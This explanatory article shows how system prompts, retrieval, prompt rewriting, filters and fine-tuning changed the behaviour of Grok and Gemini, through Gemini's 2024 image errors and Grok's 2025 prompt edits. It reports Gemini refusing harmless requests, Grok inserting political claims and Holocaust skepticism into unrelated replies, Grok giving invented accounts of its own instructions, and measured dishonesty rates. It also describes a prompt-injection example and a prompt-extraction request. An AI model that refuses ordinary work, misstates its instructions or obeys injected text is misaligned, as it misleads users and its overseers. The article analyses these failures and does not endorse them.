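# How system prompts and fine-tuning changed the behavior of Grok and Gemini

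## What can a company change in a chatbot without training a new model?

Grok and Gemini are chatbots, programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, makes Grok, and Google makes Gemini. Each chatbot uses a large language model, a neural network with a vast number of numerical settings called weights. The company sets the weights by training the network on text. It then adds instructions, search tools, filters and ordinary code, all of which it can change without changing the weights.

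A company's choices about system prompts and fine-tuning may sharply change a chatbot's behavior while the underlying model's capability stays the same. In May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok on X for a player's statistics. Grok's reply, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, gave a number and then, unprompted, discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company's adjustments to show a range of people had also affected images where a range was clearly wrong, such as historical scenes.

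### The path of one message

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of what users think of the instructions behind chatbots, reproduces an example that shows most of the parts in use. A user asks a chatbot whether the Philadelphia 76ers, a basketball team, won last night.

Before that question, the model's input contains the system prompt, text that the company adds to set how the model responds. In the example, it tells the model in two sentences that it is a chatbot and that it can search the web by writing a certain command. Companies also use the system prompt to set rules of conduct. Microsoft's instructions for Sydney, a chatbot it released in 2023, covered copyright, the length of answers and jokes that might hurt a group of people. Users usually can't see the system prompt, but it applies throughout the conversation and takes priority over their messages.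 If it forbids copyrighted material and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse.

The ranking depends on training as well as on the position of the text, because companies train their models to respect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" running from OpenAI through developers to users. Developers and users can override its defaults, but not a smaller set of rules.

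The conversation history comes next. A language model keeps no record of earlier messages, so the software sends them again with each new one. Some products add other information, such as stored facts about the user or the user's standing preferences. On X, where people call on Grok in the middle of public arguments, the input can also include the posts above the question.

To answer the basketball question, the model needs last night's result, which its training data cannot contain. In a process called retrieval, the model writes a search command, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the input. In the example, one web page gives the score, 121–105, and another contains an instruction to disregard the model's existing instructions and send the user's conversation to an attacker. Retrieved text has the lowest rank, so the model should use the score and ignore the instruction.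 Ranking does not solve every problem. In July 2025, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, was answering "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about an earlier episode. In response, xAI added a passage to the system prompt telling the model not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks such changes, reproduced the passage.

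Prompt rewriting, in which software alters or adds to the user's request before the model receives it, matters most for pictures. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes how this works for developers who use Imagen, Google's family of image models. A language model expands the request, and the image model works from the expanded version. In Google's example, an 18-word request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the manner of Van Gogh, becomes a paragraph of more than a hundred words. The rewriter adds details such as a tuxedo, a bow tie, swirling brushstrokes and a dramatic shadow. Google switches the feature on by default for several versions of Imagen, and developers can switch it off. They can see the rewritten text only if their own request was shorter than 30 words. The documentation does not cover the Gemini app of February 2024, though that app's picture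 feature also ran on an Imagen model.

The model then receives the text the software has assembled and produces its reply piece by piece. This text doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is the same after the conversation as it was before.

A company can place filters before and after the model. An input filter checks the request and can stop it before the model answers. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI reports that its input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. An output filter checks the reply before anyone sees it. After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, the chatbot's X account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (quoted in Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Such a filter would change what the public sees but not what the model produces.

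Ordinary code combines these parts into the model's input. It decides which instructions to load and which posts to include, so an error in that code can change the input even if nobody meant to rewrite the instructions. xAI traced Grok's July 2025 posts to an update in an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Control over these layers is uneven, and so is the speed at which they can change.

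| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Do the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company; developers can add their own where the company allows it | At once, by editing text | No |
| Conversation history | The user, by writing more; the company, by deciding how much to pass on | With every message | No |
| Retrieved text | Whoever writes the pages or posts; the company, by choosing sources and when to search | Continuously | No |
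| Prompt rewriting | The company; sometimes developers, who can switch it off | At once | No |
| The model | Whoever holds the weights | Slowly for fine-tuning, more slowly still for a new model | Yes |
| Filters and surrounding code | The company | At once for a simple rule; longer for a filter that is itself a trained model | No |

Companies edit the system prompt first because it is quick. When users complained that OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun to flatter them, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. Anthropic's published instructions for its chatbot Claude went within months from permitting some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic examples. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI edited the prompt straight away and announced that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", according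 to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

Companies test a new model at length before release and publish some of the results, but Neumann and colleagues observe that companies rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts.

### Between a new model and a new instruction

Training a model from the start begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in an enormous quantity of text. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the network's weights, and over many repetitions the weights come to encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and skills such as programming. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the material for Grok 4 included public internet data, data from outside suppliers, data from users and contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. Pretraining is the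 expensive part of making a model, so a company does not repeat it to fix a chatbot's rude behavior.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network on selected examples or ratings. It has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, staff train the model on examples of the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the weights to favor the kind that scored well. The scores can come from people, from another model, or from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. xAI uses all of these. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a report on the model's launch, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on mathematics, code and other data, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of reasoning.

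Fine-tuning changes a model's weights without training a new model from scratch, which would cost far more. As with a prompt edit, a company can use it to target one habit, such as refusing certain requests or sounding friendlier. The company can undo it by restoring the old weights, but not by deleting a line, and nobody can tell from the new weights what the company asked for. The new pattern can also spread further than intended. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that Grok's behavior in May 2025 might have come from fine-tuning that made the model apply a newly learned pattern far too widely. He also named the system prompt as a possible cause. The two may be hard to tell apart from the replies alone, though they leave different clues. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued to the same outlet that a subtler change to the weights would have affected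 only relevant questions and would have taken much longer.

Fine-tuning may also change what a model is capable of. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes an international scientific assessment, notes that models increasingly gain skill from refinements made after pretraining, especially in mathematics and programming. Editing a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but fine-tuning alters them, so testing is needed to find out whether the model can still do everything it could before.

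Company statements often leave unclear whether a change involved further training. Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the picture feature in Gemini, and he distinguished the Gemini app from Google's "underlying AI models". In everyday use, "tuned" could mean further training, a rewriting step or a set of instructions, and only further training changes the model's weights.

### Capability and behavior

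Capability is what a model can do under the best conditions, as measured by tests of skill and knowledge. Behavior is what the model does by default in a given deployment, such as which claims it makes, which requests it refuses, what it brings up without being asked, and whose tone it imitates.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Napoleon was short. The company's system prompt reads "Answer factual questions accurately in one sentence", and the chatbot replies that he stood about 1.68 meters, roughly average for a Frenchman of his time. The company then changes the system prompt to "You host a comedy show. Play along with popular legends and never correct a guest." Asked the same question, the same model replies that Napoleon's horse had to kneel before he could climb on. The model's weights encode both the measurement and the legend, and the system prompt determines which one the chatbot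 gives. Someone who saw only the second reply might conclude that the model had its history wrong, but restoring the first prompt would bring back the correct height.

Developers deliberately change a chatbot's behavior every day by giving it instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes an instruction that tells the model to act as a math tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student. The model can solve the equation, but the instruction determines how much of the solution it shows the student.

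xAI has measured an effect of the same kind on a smaller model, Grok 4 Fast. It used a set of 1,000 questions with the name MASK, which puts a model under pressure to state something false, establishes separately what the model answers without the pressure, and counts the contradictions. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) the company reports a dishonesty rate of 47 percent. Adding three sentences to the system prompt, which told the model to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user, brought the rate down to 21 percent. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same sentences achieved much less, a fall from 63 percent to 54. These are a company's figures for its own product, and xAI published no knowledge scores with and without the added sentences, so the experiment bears on behavior alone.

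Tests of a model's capabilities also have to account for its instructions. A model instructed in its system prompt to deny any knowledge of Napoleon would fail a quiz on him that it could otherwise pass. For this reason, xAI removes its safeguards before testing its models' knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

### One model, several Groks

People use Grok in three main ways. On X, they tag the chatbot's account, @grok, in a post, and it usually replies with a public post of under 450 characters. In the Grok app or on its website, they chat with it privately. Software developers connect their own programs to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. SpaceXAI publishes separate prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok account, so it can edit one without changing the other.

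The API gives outsiders their closest access to a model, but the company can still add instructions and filters there. With Grok 4 Fast, xAI puts a safety prompt before every conversation, followed by any system prompt the developer has written, and also filters inputs. The Grok 4 website did not let users set a custom system prompt. When xAI tested the website and API versions of Grok 4 on biology and chemistry, their scores were mostly within three percentage points of each other. On a test of practical virology, however, the website version scored 71 percent and the API version 60 percent. xAI does not explain the gap. It may come from differences in the setup around the model, which would mean that how people access a model can slightly affect even its scores on knowledge tests.

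An outsider also cannot assume that all the versions run on the same weights on a given day. In August 2026 the company released Grok 4.6 to API customers and in its coding tools, with release on the website, the mobile apps and X to follow later, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). If @grok and the API answer the same question differently, the cause may be the system prompt, the posts in the thread, the search results, a filter or a different model. A sober reply through the API therefore does not show that @grok would have given the same one.

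## Why did Gemini draw the wrong people in 2024?

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google powers up Bard with Gemini Pro and releases new AI tools* (2024). Bard used Imagen 2, a separate model that turns written descriptions into images. Google's launch post, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, lists guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit images and filters against images of named people. It also describes extensive red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output, but does not mention historical accuracy.

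Within three weeks Google had renamed the chatbot Gemini, and users were posting its mistakes on X. The pictures included Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Others showed Vikings as people of color. Some users also complained that Gemini would not draw white people at all.

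Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, senior vice president Raghavan published the explanation discussed above. On 27 February, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in a memo to staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more rigorous testing. Albergotti (2024) printed the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*.

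Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told programmers in San Francisco, "We definitely messed up on the image generation," and blamed mostly "not thorough testing". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported the remark on 4 March in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, along with a $90 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Brin also said that Gemini should by then be at least 80 percent better on the cases Google had tested. The public could not check that claim for pictures of people, because the app was not drawing them at the time.

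Pichai's staff had hoped to relaunch within weeks, but it took six months. 9to5Google (2024) reported the return on 28 August. The relaunched version used a newer model, Imagen 3, and Google opened it first to paying subscribers writing in English. It would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles", and warned that some pictures would still be wrong.

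### Google's two explanations

Raghavan gave two causes, which account for different complaints.

One cause was Google's adjustment for variety. Google wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce people of more than one ethnicity. It conceded that its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request that names a historical group. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, had already made this distinction on X, where he said that Google would keep varying the people in "open-ended prompts" and would tune the system further for historical contexts (Fortune, 2024).

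The other cause, Raghavan wrote, was that "over time" the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. This accounts for the refusals, but it is unclear what "over time" means. A model's weights do not change through use, so if its behavior changed, someone had retrained it, reworded its instructions or altered a filter. Raghavan did not say which, or whether it happened before or after the launch.

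A Fox News Digital journalist asked Gemini several times for a picture of a white person. Gemini refused each time, saying the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race", according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image generator*. When asked why such a picture would be harmful, Gemini gave a bulleted list of reasons. The refusals show how Gemini behaved, but the reasons it gave are much weaker evidence of what Google had told it to do, because a language model generates a justification the same way it generates any other text, whether or not there is a rule behind it.

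It is also unclear how consistent the refusals were. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* could not reproduce the wider claims about race, and Gemini had refused other journalists' requests for images of both Black and white people. Raghavan wrote that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

### What the tuning was for

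Image generators are known to draw stereotypes. They learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, many of which contain mostly white people and show most doctors as men. When a user leaves a detail open, the generators tend to fill it in with the most common case, drawing a doctor as a man and a nurse as a woman. Critics had already faulted OpenAI's image tools for showing mainly white people in professional jobs and Black people in stereotyped roles.

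Companies cannot easily remove this pattern from the training data, so they look for ways around it, such as changing the user's request. OpenAI has ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts before they reach its image model, DALL-E 3, so that a request for a typical American yields white, Asian and Black people. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) describes this and says Google "appears" to use a similar mechanism.

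*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much adding such words reduces the factual accuracy of images. Google had switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, so the researchers tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, instead.

The researchers compiled 756 entries, each naming a group of participants in a real historical event, such as the delegates to a congress or the soldiers in a battle. A language model proposed the events and then labeled the race or gender of the participants from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93 percent of the labels correct. The researchers asked each image model for a picture showing the faces of representative members of the group. They repeated the request with one of two additions, either an instruction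 to show people "from diverse gender / racial groups" or a statement that anyone could belong to the group irrespective of gender, skin color or race.

Software then found the faces in each picture and sorted them by race into seven categories or by gender into two. For race, Wan and colleagues scored each picture on how many of the seven categories it got right, either by showing a group that took part or by leaving out one that did not. They made the same calculation for the most common group alone. They also subtracted the number of groups that took part from the number in the picture and divided by seven, so a positive figure means the picture shows too many groups.

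The results for race with DALL-E 3 were as follows. The last two columns of the table cover all the groups present.

| Request to DALL-E 3 | Most common group correct | Groups correctly shown or left out | Surplus of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Same phrase, plus facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 15.0% |
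| With "irrespective of" wording | 72.2% | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Same wording, plus facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 14.4% |

A surplus of 19 percent is about one and a third racial groups too many per picture, and 28 percent is about two. DALL-E 3 was already drawing the wrong mix, and the added words made it worse. Part of the original error may come from OpenAI's own prompt rewriting, if it also ran on the interface the researchers used. Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy. It got 63.7 percent of groups correct without the added words and 60.8 or 58.6 percent with them, depending on the phrase.

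The paper's headline figure, a rise of about 182 percent in surplus diversity, is an average of four DALL-E 3 comparisons. Most of it comes from the two on gender, where the surplus rose from only 5 percent to 21. One of those gender rows also matches a Stable Diffusion row to the second decimal in every column, which looks like a copying error. The race figures are safer to rely on.

Rows three and five of the table show the researchers' remedy. Before DALL-E 3 makes the picture, a language model looks up who took part in the event and adds those facts to the request, next to the words about diversity. With Wikipedia as the source, accuracy on race was higher than with the plain request. DALL-E 3's weights did not change, so both the losses and the gains came from the text it received.

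### One request, with four words added

If a user asks Gemini for "German soldiers in 1943" and software adds "from diverse racial groups" before the request reaches the image model, the model receives a single description that calls for both wartime German uniforms and people of several races. The description doesn't specify that the historical setting should limit the racial mix, so the model draws men of various races in Nazi uniform.

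The same four words do no harm in a request for a person walking a dog, who can be of any race. A rewriting step that adds them to every request involving people will work well on everyday scenes but fail on historical ones, unless someone writes an exception or supplies the missing fact, as Wan and colleagues did. Someone who tested the feature mainly on football players and dog-walkers would probably never see the failure.

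People got similar results from Gemini. The Decoder reported that a request for a "photo of a German soldier 1943" could return stylized images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms. Another user ran into both of Google's problems. According to the Bangkok Post, Gemini first refused to draw a German soldier from 1943, then returned several images when the user misspelled the word as "Solidier". If the misspelling made the difference, something in the system was reacting to particular words more than to the subject. One user's experience cannot settle that, because a chatbot may answer the same request differently on a second try.

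### Which layer failed

The four added words are an illustration. Google has not confirmed that Gemini added such words to image requests, and it never published the feature's instructions. Reports of hidden additions are based on the chatbot's answers to users who asked how it worked, which are unreliable because a chatbot can invent instructions, and on the judgment of outside experts who recognized a familiar technique.

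Google confirmed that it deliberately adjusted the feature to show a range of people, and that this adjustment caused the historical errors. A step that rewrote users' prompts, a standing instruction to the chatbot, or fine-tuning on varied pictures could each have produced those errors.

Press accounts made the cause sound more certain than it was. Michigan Public wrote that Google had "fine-tuned" the image generator, but Raghavan had written only "tuned". Albergotti blamed errors in the models' fine-tuning, then argued in the next sentence that the fault lay in "the software guardrails" on top of the model and not in the underlying models. If he meant "fine-tuning" in its technical sense, he was blaming two different layers.

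Raghavan distinguished the Gemini app from the underlying models, which is consistent with a fault outside the weights. This is probably the best single clue, but Google had a commercial reason to make that distinction. It was also offering Imagen 2 to other companies, and Pichai's memo went on to praise recent advances in the underlying models. A useful check would have been to send the same requests to Imagen 2 through Google's cloud service, which developers could use without the app, though that service had its own safeguards.

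The fix does not show what caused the problem either. By the time Google restored pictures of people in August, it had changed the image model, the evaluation sets and the product rules together, so an improvement could have come from any of them.

John Carmack, a well-known programmer who was working on AI, called for companies to publish the guardrails they build from prompts and filters, and to "proudly stand behind" them. He suspected that many were ashamed to. Publishing Gemini's instructions would have shown whether they contained a clause about diversity and, if so, whether it had an exception for history.

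### Political bias or a badly tested aim

Conservative critics attributed the pictures to Google's politics. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, blamed Google's culture and called for Pichai to resign. The US House Judiciary Committee demanded documents from Alphabet on the inputs to Gemini's image generation, including any that promoted diversity, equity or inclusion, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). A later US executive order on AI cites the episode.

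The critics could also point to Gemini's written answers. A user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini replied that it was difficult to say definitively. Another answer equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. An adjustment to make pictures more varied cannot explain either reply. Brin acknowledged that the text model "leans left in many cases" and said that Google did not know why. He denied that the lean was intentional and said that any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would produce similar statements if tested deeply, but he gave no measurements. If he was right, some of the lean came from training material or methods shared across the industry, and Google's internal culture explains less of it.

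Albergotti disagreed. He thought Google had tried to reduce bias and botched it, and that nobody there had set out to make the pope a woman or the Vikings Black. Brin's remark about testing supports him. So do the pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms, since it is hard to see what political program they would serve, and they look like the result of a rule applied everywhere.

The evidence on the pictures therefore suggests that Google had a reasonable aim but tested poorly. This does not fully answer the critics, because the mistakes a team tests for depend partly on which ones it worries about. Google evidently checked whether its pictures showed too few kinds of people much more carefully than whether they showed too many. Its internal test plans might show how much politics influenced that choice, but the company has not published them.

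### Later Google image models

Google's newer image models draw on more outside knowledge. Nano Banana 2, released on 26 February 2026, uses the Gemini model's general knowledge, along with information and images from web search, according to Social Media Today's *Google introduces next iteration of AI image generation model*. Google says this helps it render specific subjects more accurately. Wan and colleagues tested a similar remedy, giving the image model the facts along with the request.

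Google later got into trouble because the same model refused too little, after refusing too much in 2024. On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to the web version of Google Earth that let users choose any place on the map and describe what to add or change. Henk van Ess, a digital investigations specialist, used it to add a refugee camp on the US–Mexico border, a nuclear site in Iran, a fatal accident in Amsterdam, and a hospital and bomb craters in Gaza. The system refused none of his requests, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Google убрала ИИ-генератор из Google Earth спустя сутки после запуска*. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images from war zones, said users were already adding military positions and labeling buildings as schools.

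Google replied that the invented scenes had not replaced the real imagery or appeared to other Google Earth users. It still withdrew the tool after a day, "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails", as quoted in TechRadar's *After users 'violate' Google's policies with misinformation, it pulls AI image generation*.

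## What did the edits to Grok's prompt do in February and May 2025?

Google never specified which layer of Gemini had produced its wrong pictures, but xAI was more forthcoming about Grok. In February and again in May 2025, users noticed that Grok had started handling a political subject strangely, and both times xAI confirmed that someone had edited Grok's prompt.

### The February instruction

xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025. Within days, a user asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it named Donald Trump. The Verge, a technology news site, asked who deserved it purely for their influence on public discourse and technology, and Grok named Musk, according to Deccan Herald (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, called this a terrible failure. xAI quickly added an instruction to the prompt, and Grok began to answer such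 questions with "As an AI, I am not allowed to make that choice." The company promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported. The patch blocked the answer but left alone whatever in the model had produced it.

On 23 February, X users found a second instruction. One of them had asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to "print out all instructions" it followed to find an answer, eWeek reported. The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". X user Wyatt Walls identified the line as part of the prompt that handles search results, according to Latin Times (2025). If he was right, the edit told the model to discard some of its search results.

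The instruction to ignore certain sources did not work very well. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for biggest disinformation spreader. This may be because such an instruction does not remove what a model learned in training.

Babuschkin confirmed on X that an employee had made the edit "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as quoted by Fortune (2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to Windows Central, he also wrote that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He presented the episode as a sign of openness because users had been able to read the prompt. The Decoder noted that the same prompt contained an instruction never to display it.

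Euronews' fact-checkers confirmed that the instruction was gone and found that Grok now named Musk. This is a fairly clean comparison of Grok's answers with and without the instruction. By 13 April, however, the answer had softened. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both replied to several versions of the question that the biggest spreader was hard to identify. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected further fine-tuning or some adjustment of the model's output. But Grok 2 and Grok 3 are different models, so a change to something they shared, such as their search sources, would be a simpler explanation, and nobody outside xAI could check it.

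### The edit of 14 May

The May episode concerned the claim that white people in South Africa, especially farmers, are the victims of a genocide. Police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the motive is usually theft. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has promoted the claim, and President Trump repeated it that week as his administration received its first group of white South Africans as refugees.

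Grok had been contradicting Musk's claims about white genocide in South Africa. On 24 March he complained that the "legacy media" never mentioned it. When a user asked Grok about this, it replied that no trustworthy sources backed him up, according to Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*. On 13 May Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses. The original poster said the crosses stood for murdered white farmers, but Grok told users that they commemorated victims of every race.

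At about 3:15 AM Pacific time the next morning, someone edited the @grok account's prompt, xAI later said. Users noticed that afternoon. When one asked how many times HBO's streaming service had changed its name, Grok answered twice since 2020, then switched abruptly to "white genocide" and said it was "skeptical of both narratives". Gizmodo's reporters asked "@grok is this true?" about a comedy writer's 2024 photo of his puppy. The reply discussed farm murders and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers.

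Some replies leaned further toward the claim of white genocide in South Africa. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) describes a user asking where a photo of a grassy landscape was taken. Grok replied that the question was probably unrelated to South African farm attacks, then discussed them anyway and added that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted".

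The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. By Thursday, 15 May, Grok's answers to Fortune's reporters described white genocide as a "widely debunked claim".

### Why one topic turned up everywhere

@grok's system prompt is included with every request, so an instruction on South African politics is in the model's input even when somebody asks about a puppy. The model has to work out from the text whether the instruction is relevant, because no separate program does this. If the instruction is to give a particular response, with no condition such as "if the user asks about South Africa", the model has to guess when to give it.

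Google's tuning of Gemini for variety had a similar flaw, because it applied a rule to cases where that rule made no sense. The push for variety spoiled Gemini's answers themselves, while Grok often answered the question and then added the unwanted material.

Some of Grok's replies stayed on topic. When Gizmodo asked @grok about a famous joke post in which a man spends $3,600 on candles, Grok correctly explained that it was satire. It also gave a normal answer to a question about a Time magazine article. Gizmodo guessed that Grok got the candle post right because people had asked about it before. A post with plenty of text may also have given the model more to respond to than a bare photo did, but a handful of tests is too few to separate these explanations.

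Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the South African answer when she posted a photo from a dog show. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" it, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. But the wording did vary, as it would if a model were following an instruction to make those points. Code that pasted in a fixed passage would have produced the same sentences each time.

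A fixation of this kind does not prove that someone edited the prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude in which it had amplified the parts of the network associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, this Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Riedl told 404 Media that xAI could have done something similar to Grok. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Anthropic's method took far more work than editing text. Grok's change appeared and vanished within a day, which fits a prompt edit better.

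### Grok's account of its own instructions

Before xAI explained Grok's behavior, users were asking Grok about it. Grok told Fortune that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the white genocide narrative as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* quotes another version that adds an order to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated".

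If the last phrase is genuine, the model followed its instructions, and whoever wrote them wanted the topic raised everywhere. If it is not, the model probably applied a narrower instruction too broadly, as Golbeck guessed.

Grok's report cannot settle this, because it may be an invention, like the reasons Gemini gave for its refusals. A chatbot can copy an instruction that is still in its input, as Grok did in February, when Babuschkin confirmed the report. But once a company has deleted the instruction, the model can only generate a plausible story, perhaps from X posts in which people are already guessing. Grok's answer to Fortune included the claim that the issue "has since been addressed". If that was true, the instruction was probably no longer in its input.

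Grok also gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. When CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote white genocide, it replied that it had not, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The unwanted replies also don't fit the reported wording well. A model told to accept the claim as real should have asserted it, but most of the published replies hedged. In one, Grok explained a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite and mentioned that courts dismiss white genocide as a myth. Other instructions to be skeptical may have made the model hedge, or the real instruction may have been milder than the one Grok reported.

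### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed. Grok replied that "mainstream sources" put the figure at about six million, but said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", according to CTech. Historians have documented the figure thoroughly. The next day Grok attributed the reply to an unauthorized change on 14 May that had made it question mainstream narratives, and said the problem "was corrected by May 15", as quoted in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). Futurism (2025) reported that in another reply Grok defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

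Many reports therefore linked the Holocaust reply to the same edit, but the link came from Grok. The Decoder (19 May) and The Express Tribune (2025) both reported that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* states that xAI blamed the edit, but it quotes no company statement saying so and may have treated Grok's replies as the company's position.

Another possible cause is an instruction in the prompt that xAI published in May: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) describes replies in which Grok seems to have applied this instruction to the wrong subjects. Asked for biographical details about the actor Timothée Chalamet, Grok expressed caution about mainstream accounts of his career. It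 also estimated a 60 to 70 percent chance that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump had been at least partly staged.

If the published instruction caused the Holocaust reply, reversing the unauthorized edit would not have fixed the problem, because xAI had chosen to keep that instruction. The Decoder suggested instead that the reply was a side effect of the edit, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust, but nobody has shown which change, if any, caused this.

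### What xAI admitted and promised

xAI published its explanation on X late on Thursday, 15 May, nearly two days after the edit. VentureBeat reproduces it in full. The statement describes an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies. Whoever made the change had circumvented the existing review process.

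The company promised to:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change
- add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review
- set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

The value of xAI's promise to publish its prompts depends on whether the published prompts match the live ones, and by July Willison had reason to doubt that they did. None of xAI's three promises was to test a new prompt before release. A reviewer might well have rejected this instruction for its politics, but would have found it harder to predict that it would affect Grok's reply to a photo of a puppy. The sure way to find out is to run the new prompt on ordinary questions. Riedl thought that if a prompt change was the cause, xAI had not tested it enough.

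xAI's admission is the best evidence that a prompt edit was the cause. The timing supports this independently, which matters because a rogue edit is a convenient explanation for a company, since it puts the blame on one person. Grok gave conventional answers about South Africa on 13 May, raised the subject in unrelated conversations on the 14th and gave conventional answers again on the 15th. Retraining a model twice in that time would be very difficult. How quickly the edit took effect is less certain. The edit came just after 6 AM on the US East Coast, and according to The New York Times the first complaints came in the afternoon. Either few people noticed during the morning or the change took some hours to reach the public. xAI did not say when it made the repair.

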